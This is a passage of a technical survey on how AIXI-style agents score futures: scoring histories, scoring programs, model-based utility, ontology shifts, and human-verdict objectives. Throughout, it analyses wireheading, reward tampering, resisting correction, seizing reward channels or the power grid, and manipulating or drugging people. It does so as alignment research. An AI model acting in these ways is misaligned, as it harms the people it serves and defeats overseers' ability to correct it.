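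The result depends on what the utility function scores. Researchers have proposed scoring whole histories, the programs that might be generating the world, or objects in the agent's learned world model. Suppose a machine looks after a greenhouse that it can see only through a camera, and its designer wants the plants to stay alive.

### Scoring the history

In 2011 Daniel Dewey described an agent that scores its whole history and called it an observation-utility maximiser. Anja Heinisch proposed a version of AIXI along these lines, which Alex Mennen (2012) restates in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A function $u$ of the complete history takes the place of the sum of rewards:

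$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI is the special case in which $u$ adds up the rewards in the percepts. If $u$ ignores the rewards, they are only another observation, and the agent gains nothing by raising them.

The agent might still rewrite its utility function $u$. Orseau and Ring describe a temptation to do so, the Simpleton's Gambit, in which the agent gets maximal utility forever but becomes a simpleton that always takes the same default action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent's response to such an offer depends on how it values its future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function, but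 assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the actions however it changes its own code. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but predicts what the modified agent would do.

Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant utility of 1 totals 10. If the agent refuses the offer, it expects 0.5 per step under its present utility function. The simpleton's default action would yield 0.1 per step under that function and 1 under the new one.

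| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general pattern for three kinds of agent. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that gives everything the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only make modifications that leave it acting equally well by its original utility function. This holds even if it can make any modification at any time, but the proof assumes that it knows what each modification would do.

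Simply inserting $u$ into AIXI's equation gives an agent that is ignorant of its own calculation, because AIXI's hypotheses leave that calculation out. The agent then has no motive to rewrite $u$, but it could still do so by mistake.

Realistic agents have a different drawback, which is that they will resist correction. If the designer got $u$ wrong and wants to fix it, the agent will resist because a corrected successor would do worse by the agent's current function. Dewey's own remedy, an agent that learns its utility function over time, can have a similar problem, because the agent may prefer to stop learning and keep the function it has.

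The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with its percepts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that would never redefine winning in its own code but might still alter the chessboard program to report high rewards for lost games.

The greenhouse machine can do the same. Suppose $u$ counts the days on which the camera shows green leaves. If watering keeps the leaves green nine days out of ten, and a photograph taped over the lens looks green every day, the photograph scores higher. An agent that correctly maximizes $u$ will therefore choose the photograph. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box for the same reason.

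Since the history includes the agent's actions, $u$ could subtract points for covering the lens. Mennen accepts that this helps a little, but points out that the agent would exploit any flaw in the prohibition. The designer would therefore have to anticipate every sequence of actions that puts a false picture in front of a camera, including asking a visitor to put it there.

### Scoring the program behind the percepts

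Mennen's own proposal starts from the fact that, in AIXI's formal world, the program that generates the percepts and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. The utility function should therefore score those. In the original equation the score stands outside the sum over programs, so he moves it inside:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

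A utility function lets the agent care about things it will never see. A program that describes the greenhouse can keep track of the plants behind the photograph in its internal states, even if they don't appear in its outputs. If unwatered plants die in every program that fits the machine's experience, covering the lens with the photograph improves the picture but lowers the score. Mennen concludes that the agent is in no danger of wireheading.

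A function over histories could produce the same behaviour. It would have to give each history the average score of the programs that could have produced it:

$$u(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)=\frac{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,a_{1:m})}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Both sums run over the programs that print $e_{1:m}$ when they read $a_{1:m}$. If we put this average into the first equation, the denominator cancels and we get Mennen's equation. So a utility function over histories can express the designer's wish in principle, but the designer would have to work out in advance what every possible history implies about the plants, an inference that Mennen's equation leaves to the agent.

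His conclusion still depends on $u$ being right about every program, which is very hard for a designer to ensure. The function has to find the plants in any code that the universal machine can run. One program may simulate the greenhouse atom by atom, another may keep a short list of plants and water levels, and a third may compute only the camera's pictures. All three might print the same percepts whatever the agent does. No experience could then tell them apart, and their relative weights would depend only on their length.

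If the picture program is ten bits shorter than the others, it has 1,024 times the weight of each. This does no harm if $u$ counts no plants in it and gives it the same score whatever the agent does. But if $u$ counts the pictures as plants, the agent again has reason to tape a photograph over the lens, because doing so scores well under the program with the most weight.

The real world may also be missing from the list of programs. This happens if the world contains something as complex as AIXI itself. The agent then relies on programs that imitate its percepts well, but what happens inside them may not resemble the real world in the respects that $u$ scores.

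### Scoring objects in a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) draws on the way people judge things they can't see. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. He bases that judgement on his mental model of the house, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would make the model wrong. Watching a film does no harm, because he uses what he sees only to update his ideas about a make-believe world.

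Hibbard's agent first looks for the one program that best explains its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h):=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

These programs may involve chance. For instance, a program that prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the record 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. The agent then considers the different courses $z$ that the program's internal states might have taken, and weighs the utility of each by its probability:

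$$u(h):=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z)$$

If only the plants' survival matters, the utility is the probability that they are alive. Suppose the learned model gives them a 0.9 chance of surviving with water and a 0.05 chance without it. Covering the lens with a photograph of green plants and neglecting the real ones then scores 0.05, even though the plants look healthy on camera. The record of actions is essential because the model uses it to infer that the camera is showing a photograph.

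This removes the incentive to use a delusion box if the agent has learned what the box does. Hibbard demonstrates the approach on two small examples and does not claim a proof for any broad class of agents. He explains that a designer who knows the whole environment, as in chess, can define the utility directly, but that no utility function of this kind is possible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. The physical world lies between these extremes, because designers know some of what it contains but cannot program a complete model of it.

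If the valued objects are in the physical world, the designer has to describe them before the agent has a model of that world. Hibbard suggests describing them with text, images, sounds, tables of numbers or mathematical descriptions, which the agent would match against structures in its model. A separate training function makes the agent explore until its model is good enough, and then the real utility function replaces it. If the descriptions match nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps searching.

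A wrong match would be worse than no match. A good model of the greenhouse contains both the plants and any pictures of healthy plants, and the agent could match its photographs of healthy plants to the pictures instead. The agent also relies on a single program, which is another weakness. If the best explanation has a probability of 60 per cent and implies that the plants are fine, the agent ignores the 40 per cent chance that they are not. Mennen's sum over programs would take that chance into account.

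### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Both designs face the ontology problem, because the agent has to identify what its utility function assigns value to in whatever world model it comes to use. An ontology is the set of objects and states a model uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can't plan towards its goal until it has worked out what the goal means in the new model.

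AIXI avoids this problem because its goal refers only to rewards, which have the same form whatever it learns about the world. This also makes it vulnerable to tampering. De Blanc therefore rejects the approach, since designers care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

He proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. Suppose $U_0$ scores the states of the old model, and a map $\phi$ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. Then $U_0(\phi(s))$ scores the new state $s$. The map can be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another.

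To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction. If a state is translated into the other model, the result of an action is predicted there, and that result is translated back, the answer should be nearly the same as predicting it directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. He measures the total disagreement with the KL divergence and uses a simple search to minimize it.

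He tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The new second cell corresponded to the old second cell, the new fourth cell to the old third cell, and the new middle cell to each of the old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

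The goal carries over easily because the agent can see the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth cell and about 0.5 to the new third. That is correct if the designer meant "next to the right end", but not if the designer meant "third from the left". Both descriptions pick out the same cell in a four-cell corridor, so the designer had no reason to choose between them, and comparing the two models could not reveal which was meant.

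De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it is too slow for large ones. Mennen's agent needs no translation when its beliefs change, because its utility function covers every program from the start. But the designer then has to solve the problem for every computable ontology before switching the agent on.

### Which utility functions AIXI can accept

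Wyeth and Hutter leave open what an agent should value and study which utility functions can be used mathematically. Their agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over histories, so its percepts no longer need to contain a reward.

An agent that lives forever may have no best policy. In Mennen's example, the agent can take action $a$ or $b$ at each step. Its utility is $1-\tfrac1n$ if it first takes $b$ at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Taking $b$ one step later always gives a higher utility, so an agent that follows the formula never takes $b$ and gets 0.

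Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. Roughly, what happens after step $t$ must affect the utility less and less as $t$ grows. They show that an optimal policy then exists. A discounted sum of bounded utilities meets this condition. For example, with the discount factor of 0.9 from the Simpleton's Gambit, everything from the hundredth step onwards can change the total by at most about 0.0003, out of a maximum of 10.

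Histories that stop early are harder to deal with. Some programs in AIXI's prior print a few percepts and then never print another. No algorithm can separate these programs from the rest, so the prior has to include them, and the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. When the objective is a sum of rewards, the missing probability needs no special treatment because it adds nothing to the sum. But a utility function that scores infinite histories has no score for a history that stops.

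Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as the possibility that the world ends and the agent with it. Under this interpretation, the designer also has to specify how good every finite history is.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. When a program stops making predictions, it provides no information about what happens next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a whole set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and needs a rule for choosing under all of them at once. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which values each policy by the distribution in the set that is least favourable to it:

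$$V=\min_{p}\int u\,dp$$

A history that breaks off therefore gets the score of its worst possible continuation.

The choice between these readings can change what the agent does. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. With a discount of $2^{-t}$, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one is worth $\tfrac23$ if ending means death, so on that reading the agent chooses the safe action.

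If the end of the interaction is treated as ignorance about later rewards, the only possible rewards are still 1 and 2. Even the worst continuation then gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total discounted value of 1. The risky policy gives an extra 1 at step $t$ if the interaction has not ended, which happens with probability $2^{-t}$. These extra rewards add $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\ldots=\tfrac13$, so the total is $\tfrac43$ and the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value rises above $\tfrac23$.

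| Possible rewards | Missing probability means | Cautious policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −5/3 |

In the third row, a reward of 0 is possible but never occurs. That possibility still makes the worst continuation worth 0, so the agent becomes cautious again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always give the same values when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

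The last two rows subtract 3 from every reward. In an interaction that never ended, this would lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. On the death reading, the subtraction reverses the ranking because dying now saves the agent from further losses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that agents with only negative rewards behave suicidally on this reading. On the ignorance reading, the risky policy's value remains higher by $\tfrac13$.

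The ignorance reading can also make values easier to compute. Suppose a program can approximate $u$ from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, if $u$ is also continuous and never negative, a program can approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. The death reading doesn't guarantee this in general, and the guarantee fails, for example, when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter's result doesn't bring AIXI itself much closer to being computable, since the known approximation to AIXI needs only limit computability, a weaker property. But the result may help to show that the bounded variant AIXI*tl* approaches the ideal.

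No decisive argument supports either reading. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has justified the death interpretation, and the paper concedes that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. A third option, going back to Solomonoff, is to drop the programs that have stopped predicting and rescale the rest, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to do this.

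Their theory allows almost any goal but does not specify which one to use. It applies equally to a function that values living plants and to one that values photographs of them, as long as both are continuous. Wyeth does not expect a function that is both safe and useful to be easy to write down, and he says the paper does not address that problem directly.

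## What changes when the agent values the future only through what people want?

AIXI may already know what people want. If a person controls its reward with a button, AIXI needs a good model of her to predict when she will press it, including what pleases her and what would horrify her. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) point out that AIXI cannot use her values as its own, even if it has reconstructed them perfectly. They only help it predict the reward, so her horror matters to AIXI only if she stops pressing the button.

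A different family of designs takes the agent's objective from what people want, so the designer doesn't write a score for living plants or anything else. The agent still predicts where each plan leads, but it then uses a human model, the part of the design that represents what people want, to determine how much they want that future. This leaves open which people's preferences the agent should use, since people change over time and the agent can change them.

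### Four ways to score a future

Let $h$ be a complete history up to the horizon $m$, and let $k$ be the present step. Let $V_t(h)$ be the value that people as they are at step $t$ put on $h$, according to the human model. The agent could choose its plan by any of four scores, each an expectation over the futures the plan might lead to.

| Objective | The agent maximises | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
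| Future reward | $\mathbb E[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ | A signal that arrives later |
| Fixed rule | $\mathbb E[u(h)]$ | A rule that mentions nobody's preferences |
| Later verdict | $\mathbb E[V_m(h)]$ | People as they will be by then |
| Present verdict | $\mathbb E[V_k(h)]$ | People as they are now |

This four-way comparison draws on several works, none of which sets out all four objectives in this form. The first objective is Hutter's, and Dewey and Mennen supplied versions of the second. The other two closely resemble objectives in Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), where the agent learns from human feedback how to score a future. A "dynamic" reward function scores the future using all the feedback the agent will have received by then, while a "stationary" one uses only the feedback it has already received. *AI Alignment with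 Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between "final" and "initial" reward.

Under the first two objectives, the agent values the future directly. The third uses people's preferences, but a plan determines both what people will judge and who they will be when they judge it. The agent can therefore raise the score either by improving the world or by changing the people who judge it.

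If the agent values the future by people's present verdict, it cares about next year only as far as people today do. It also cannot influence that verdict, because the values that count are the ones people hold before it acts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same causal point about an agent that scores the future with its current reward function. The agent might gain from tampering with that function, but it cannot do so because the function was in place before it chose its action.

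### Three plans and three choices

Suppose the machine has three plans: do its task, seize the reward channel and defend it, or alter people, with drugs or relentless persuasion, until they are pleased with whatever it does. The scores for these plans are invented.

| Plan | Reward | Later verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Seize the reward channel | 10 | −100 | −100 |
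| Alter people | 9 | 10 | −50 |

An agent that maximises reward seizes control of the reward channel. One that maximises people's later verdict alters the people, and one that maximises their present verdict does the task. The table has no column for an agent with a fixed rule because its behaviour depends on the rule. A rule that adds up rewards gives the same results as the first column, while one that counts smiling faces might favour altering people.

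Judging a plan by what people will think of it afterwards is enough to rule out seizing the reward channel, since people who have lost control of the machine will still object. This test fails only when the plan changes the people who judge it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent designed to satisfy people would have a reason to hand it out.

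The risk of discovery might restrain such an agent for a while. Suppose the attempt to alter people succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves them unchanged but furious, with a verdict of −100. The attempt is then worth $10p-100(1-p)$, which exceeds the 6 for doing the task once $p$ is above about 0.96. An agent that keeps getting better at persuasion may pass that threshold. If the agent uses people's present verdict, no probability is high enough, because even success scores −50.

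In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the result similarly depends on when the preferences used to judge it are taken. A recommender system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but a single exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. If Bob judges each step with the preferences he has at that step, $n$ steps of exposure total $100(n-2)$, so influencing him is worthwhile only if there are at least three steps. If the Bob of the final step judges every step, it is worthwhile even with a horizon of one step. If the original Bob judges every step, it is never worthwhile.

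Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the step-by-step version. They compare the standard way of training language models on human feedback to the final version, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can then gain by flattering the raters or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons depend on simplifications, but the comparisons suggest that developers can end up relying on people's later judgements without having chosen to.

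### When the human model is wrong

People's present verdict protects them only if the agent estimates it correctly. Suppose the true verdict on altering people is −50, but the human model rates it at +8. The agent then alters people, because 8 is more than 6 and its calculation uses the model's rating instead of the true verdict.

People often praise teachers, therapists and novels for having changed them, so a model that learned from such praise might wrongly predict that they would also approve of a drug that changed them.

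Even a model that is right about nearly every plan can lead the agent to a bad one if the agent searches many plans. If there are a thousand harmful plans, and each has an independent chance of one in a thousand that the model rates it above the task, the chance that the model rates at least one above the task is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. With five thousand such plans, it is over 99 per cent.

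This is a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people or machines optimise for it. Demski and Garrabrant add that a perfect copy of human judgement might not be enough. Human judgement works reasonably well on ordinary proposals, but it is not trustworthy on proposals that an optimiser has selected from an enormous number because they look good by that same judgement.

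Quantilization is a possible precaution that limits how hard the agent searches. The designer specifies a trusted distribution of actions, on which the model's average error is at most $c$. The agent then picks at random from the best fraction $f$ of that distribution, and the expected overestimate is at most $c/f$. If the average error is 0.05 points, this bound is 0.5 points when the agent chooses from the best 10 per cent and 5 points when it chooses from the best 1 per cent. But Demski and Garrabrant do not know where the trusted distribution would come from, and a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

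The agent may even have the correct information and not use it. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that knows people object to stealing, but whose plan-scoring component has not learned this yet. With the stationary reward function, the agent will probably steal until people notice and correct it. With the dynamic function, it may never start, because it foresees the correction. The stationary function relies on the component's present evaluation, so it can leave useful knowledge unused. The dynamic function relies on later evaluations, so it draws on everything the agent knows about people, including how to change them.

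Even so, I would put more weight on how better information affects each agent's choice. The agent that maximises the later verdict alters people because it correctly predicts a score of 10, so a more accurate model would not change its choice. The agent that maximises the present verdict alters people only by mistake, and would choose differently if the mistake were corrected.

### One time judged by the values of another

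Bill Hibbard made the choice of judges part of the utility function. In 2001 he had proposed that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as its reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) concedes that such an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness. He calls this corrupting the reward generator, and illustrates it with a machine that first earns its reward by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that he rewards it whatever it does. Hutter had already discussed the possibility of AIXI manipulating or threatening the people who reward it.

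Hibbard's earlier remedy for the delusion box, scoring objects in a learned model of the world, does not help here. The machine's model of the man is accurate, because he really is satisfied after the operation.

The new function takes three histories as arguments:

$$u(h_{\text{model}},\,h_{\text{judges}},\,h_{\text{future}})$$

The agent learns its model of the world, including the people in it, from the first history. The second history determines which moment's people are the judges, and the third is the future they judge. If the judges come from the future being judged, the result is the later verdict. Hibbard sets the first two arguments to the present history, which gives the present verdict.

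To calculate the score, the agent runs its learned model twice, once up to the future in question and once up to the moment of the judges. It then connects the two runs. A simulated person from the second run explores the world of the first through pictures and sound, choosing where to look, and finally rates it between 0 and 1. Since the model involves chance, the agent averages over the answers that the person might give. It also averages over the possible futures and over everyone on a list $D$ of people alive now:

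$$\sum_{z}P(z\mid h_{\text{future}},q)\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d(h_{\text{judges}})\bigl(h_d(z)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the learned model, $z$ is one course of events inside it, $h_d(z)$ is what person $d$ goes through in $z$, and $u_d(h_{\text{judges}})$ is the values $d$ holds at the moment of judging. In a later version, Hibbard gives extra weight to improvements for the least satisfied people.

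Keeping the list of people fixed removes the incentive to create new people who are easy to please. If the ratings come from people at a later time, the agent also needs a rule for those who have died by then. Suppose two people rate a future at 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Dropping the second person from the list after her death would raise the average to 0.9, so the agent would gain from the death of anyone dissatisfied. Hibbard counts a dead person's rating as 0, which lowers the average to 0.45.

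The agent needs a model of what people want before it can act on one, but it may already be dangerous while it is still learning. Hibbard therefore uses two agents. The first watches many simple assistants, each of which talks to a single person, and reports the most probable model without taking any other action. The second acts on that model. Potapov and Rodionov reject this split because new people with unknown values will keep being born. They also consider it unnecessary because, in their view, an immature agent lacks the concepts it would need to form a dangerous plan. They would instead let the agent's values grow along with its abilities.

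Hibbard accepts that seeing a future is less informative than living in it, but expects most people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. That may be too hopeful for futures that an optimiser has picked. The simulated judges see only a short stretch at the end of each history, so a future could score well by looking good only while they watch. Hibbard has not tested the design, and he says this universe lacks the resources to compute its equations exactly.

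### Still a utility maximiser

A sceptic could object that nothing has changed, because the fourth objective is an instance of the second. Everitt and Hutter write the return of an ordinary reinforcement learner as a utility function over histories, and the present verdict is also a function over histories, so we can set $u(h)=V_k(h)$. Yudkowsky recalled the underlying mathematics in a 2004 mailing-list post, where he noted that expected utility can summarise any set of decisions that satisfies certain consistency axioms.

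The objection is formally correct, but it applies equally to all the agents in the example, and they make three different choices. They differ in how the score depends on the world. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a box containing an intelligent judge who issues rewards. If the agent's goal is a high output from the box, it has a reason to hack the box. If the agent instead runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box, the judge gives a low rating to the plan to hack the box.

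The two agents also differ in what they can learn. An agent with a fixed rule can use evidence about people's wishes only for prediction, and nothing it discovers about people can show that the rule was a mistake. An agent that aims at people's present verdict can be wrong about what that verdict is, so evidence about people also helps set its goal. How it can gather that evidence without steering it is a separate problem.

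Valuing the future only through what people want does not by itself make an agent safe. General results about utility maximisers still apply, including the theorem by Everitt, Filan and colleagues that an agent that foresees changes to itself will protect its current utility function.

### Still planning far ahead

People care about their grandchildren, so an agent that does whatever best satisfies people's present preferences may plan many decades ahead. Over such a period, an agent with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

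The example could include a fourth plan, in which the machine first takes over the electricity grid and then does its task better than before. People today would rate the improved results at 9 and the takeover at −40, a total of −31, so the agent leaves the grid alone. But the grid would still be useful to it. If the human model overlooks the takeover, the plan scores 9, which is higher than doing the task without the takeover. The model therefore has to be right about which means people would accept, as well as which ends they want.

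Hibbard agrees that avoiding such harmful steps depends on accurate predictions and an accurate model of human values. He assumes that an AI more capable than people will have both. More capability should improve the model, but it also allows a wider search, which is more likely to find whatever errors remain.

Correcting an agent is a harder case, because one with a faulty model may have a reason to keep it. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles.

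| How the agent scores the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function it will have then | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
| By its current function, foreseeing how changes to it will affect later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring such effects | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |

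Scoring the future by present standards stops the tampering, whether the agent is realistic, like the one that gathers rocks, or ignorant, like the one that gathers diamonds. It does not by itself make the agent accept correction. The ignorant agent does accept correction, but it has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or other people. The results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

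An agent that works through a human model could accept correction while still planning realistically. People today generally want to be able to correct their machines, so an accurate model would give a low score to any future in which the agent has stopped them from doing so. This requires the part of the model that represents that wish to be right already, even if much of the rest is wrong.

### The danger of freezing what people want

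"People as they are now" can mean people on the day someone switched the machine on, or people at each moment when it chooses an action. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant tied to the first day refuses, and one that updates may place the order. (An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do something else again, and soothe her worries about her health until she no longer wants to eat well.)

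Tying the agent to people's first-day preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories on that day, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing him more of them. If he later loses interest by chance, the system draws him back in, against his wishes at that point. Hibbard asks whether we would want our own world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he expects later generations to regard an AI that serves our values as a catastrophe. His agent therefore has to relearn people's values periodically.

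Relearning brings back a conflict between the agent's present and future objectives. Everitt and Hutter compare an agent whose standard keeps changing to a man who makes one dental appointment after another and cancels each at the last moment. An agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by incapacitating the people who provide the feedback. In his book, Hibbard makes the update part of the agent's definition, so that the agent never chooses whether to carry it out. But he recognises in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) that the agent might still take actions that remove this part of its definition.

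He describes a dilemma. An agent that follows people's changing values has an incentive to change them, and an agent that holds them fixed while it plans has an incentive to stop the updates. He proposes that the agent follow the changing values but give a score of 0 to any action that raises the score by altering them. To detect such an action, the agent has the same stretch of history rated twice, by people as they were just before the action and by people as they were at some later time. If the earlier people rate what followed at 0.2 and the later people rate it at 0.9, the increase of 0.7 counts against the action. In the strictest version, an increase at any later time reduces the action's score to 0, while a milder version uses the average.

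This test would flag the brain surgery, but it could also flag the effects of good teaching. If the agent teaches people to play music and they come to value a world with more music in it as a result, their ratings rise in the same way. The test also compares people before and after the action, rather than with and without it, so changes that would have happened anyway can count against the agent. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the method works, and suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

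A better reply to the freezing objection may be that people today also have preferences about how they change. Many would like to be persuaded by good arguments and would hate to be drugged into agreement. An agent with an accurate model of their present values would then favour a future in which they are free to change their minds, even though it would still judge that future by their present values.

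An agent that judges the future by a person's initial preferences can even push that person's later preferences away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. If his assistant pushes him into that life, he comes to hate it and rates every further step at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still keep him writing.

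Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Their most careful proposal permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. They also observe that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. "Alter people" in the example could mean a drug for contentment or a cure for depression, and the formal structure would be the same for both.

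Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a target that starts from people as they are but goes beyond their present opinions. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what we would choose "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we hope to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for desires on which the predictions converge. In terms of the four objectives, this would replace people's present verdict with an idealised one. Drugging people next year would not change that verdict, provided the idealisation starts from people today. The verdict might also be in favour of the cure for depression and against the drug for contentment.

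In Yudkowsky's post, the extrapolated volition itself decides what the AI's code should be, rather than serving as an outside target that a separate AI tries to satisfy. It may decide to change the procedure or to write something that is not an AI of this kind. The starting point would then constrain later generations much less than a fixed list of present wishes would.

Carroll and colleagues class the proposal with objectives that privilege one set of preferences as correct, which means somebody has to choose the set. One person may think ten years of prayer would make her wiser, and another may think the same of ten years of science. Their idealised selves could want different things, so a designer who decides which experiences count as knowing more also partly decides which preferences count as correct.

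## Can an agent learn what people want without steering the answer?

An agent that serves people's wishes has to find out what those wishes are, most obviously by watching people and asking them questions. But asking is an action too, and the agent chooses its questions, like everything else it does, by what it expects to gain. Dewey's value learner, the agent that learns its utility function over time, shows how this can go wrong. It holds a pool of candidate utility functions $U$ and scores a plan $\pi$ by

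$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid\pi)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability of the complete history $h$ if the agent follows the plan, and $P_2$ is how strongly the agent would believe in each utility function after seeing all of $h$.

The problem comes from $P_2(U\mid h)$. Because $h$ runs to the end of the agent's life, this term describes what the agent will believe about $U$ by then, after its own actions have helped produce the evidence. The agent therefore has a reason to learn, since better information leads to better choices, but it may also have a reason to prefer one answer to another.

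Suppose a machine does not know which of two goals its user has. Achieving the hard goal is worth 2 and achieving the easy goal is worth 10. The machine expects that an honest question will reveal the hard goal with probability 0.9 and the easy goal with probability 0.1, so asking honestly is worth $0.9\times2+0.1\times10=2.8$. It could instead nudge her by wording the question so that she names the easy goal regardless of which goal she has. If the machine treats her answer as her true goal, nudging is worth 10.

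Now suppose the machine knows that its nudge produced her answer, so the answer doesn't change its beliefs about her true goal. It still gives the hard goal a probability of 0.9 and the easy goal 0.1. If acting on the wrong goal is worth 0, nudging her and then pursuing the easy goal is worth only $0.1\times10=1.0$. Ignoring her answer and pursuing the hard goal is worth 1.8, and asking honestly is still worth 2.8.

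Dewey's formula allows both outcomes. In the bad case, the machine predicts her answer with a model that includes the nudge but interprets the answer with a model that omits it, and so gains from the difference between $P_1$ and $P_2$.

### Choosing what to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact conditions under which an agent cannot steer a learning process. In the paper, a reward function $R$ scores complete histories, as Dewey's utility functions do, and a learning process is any rule that assigns each history a probability distribution over reward functions.

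The process is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ alone settles how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's actions only help it discover which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

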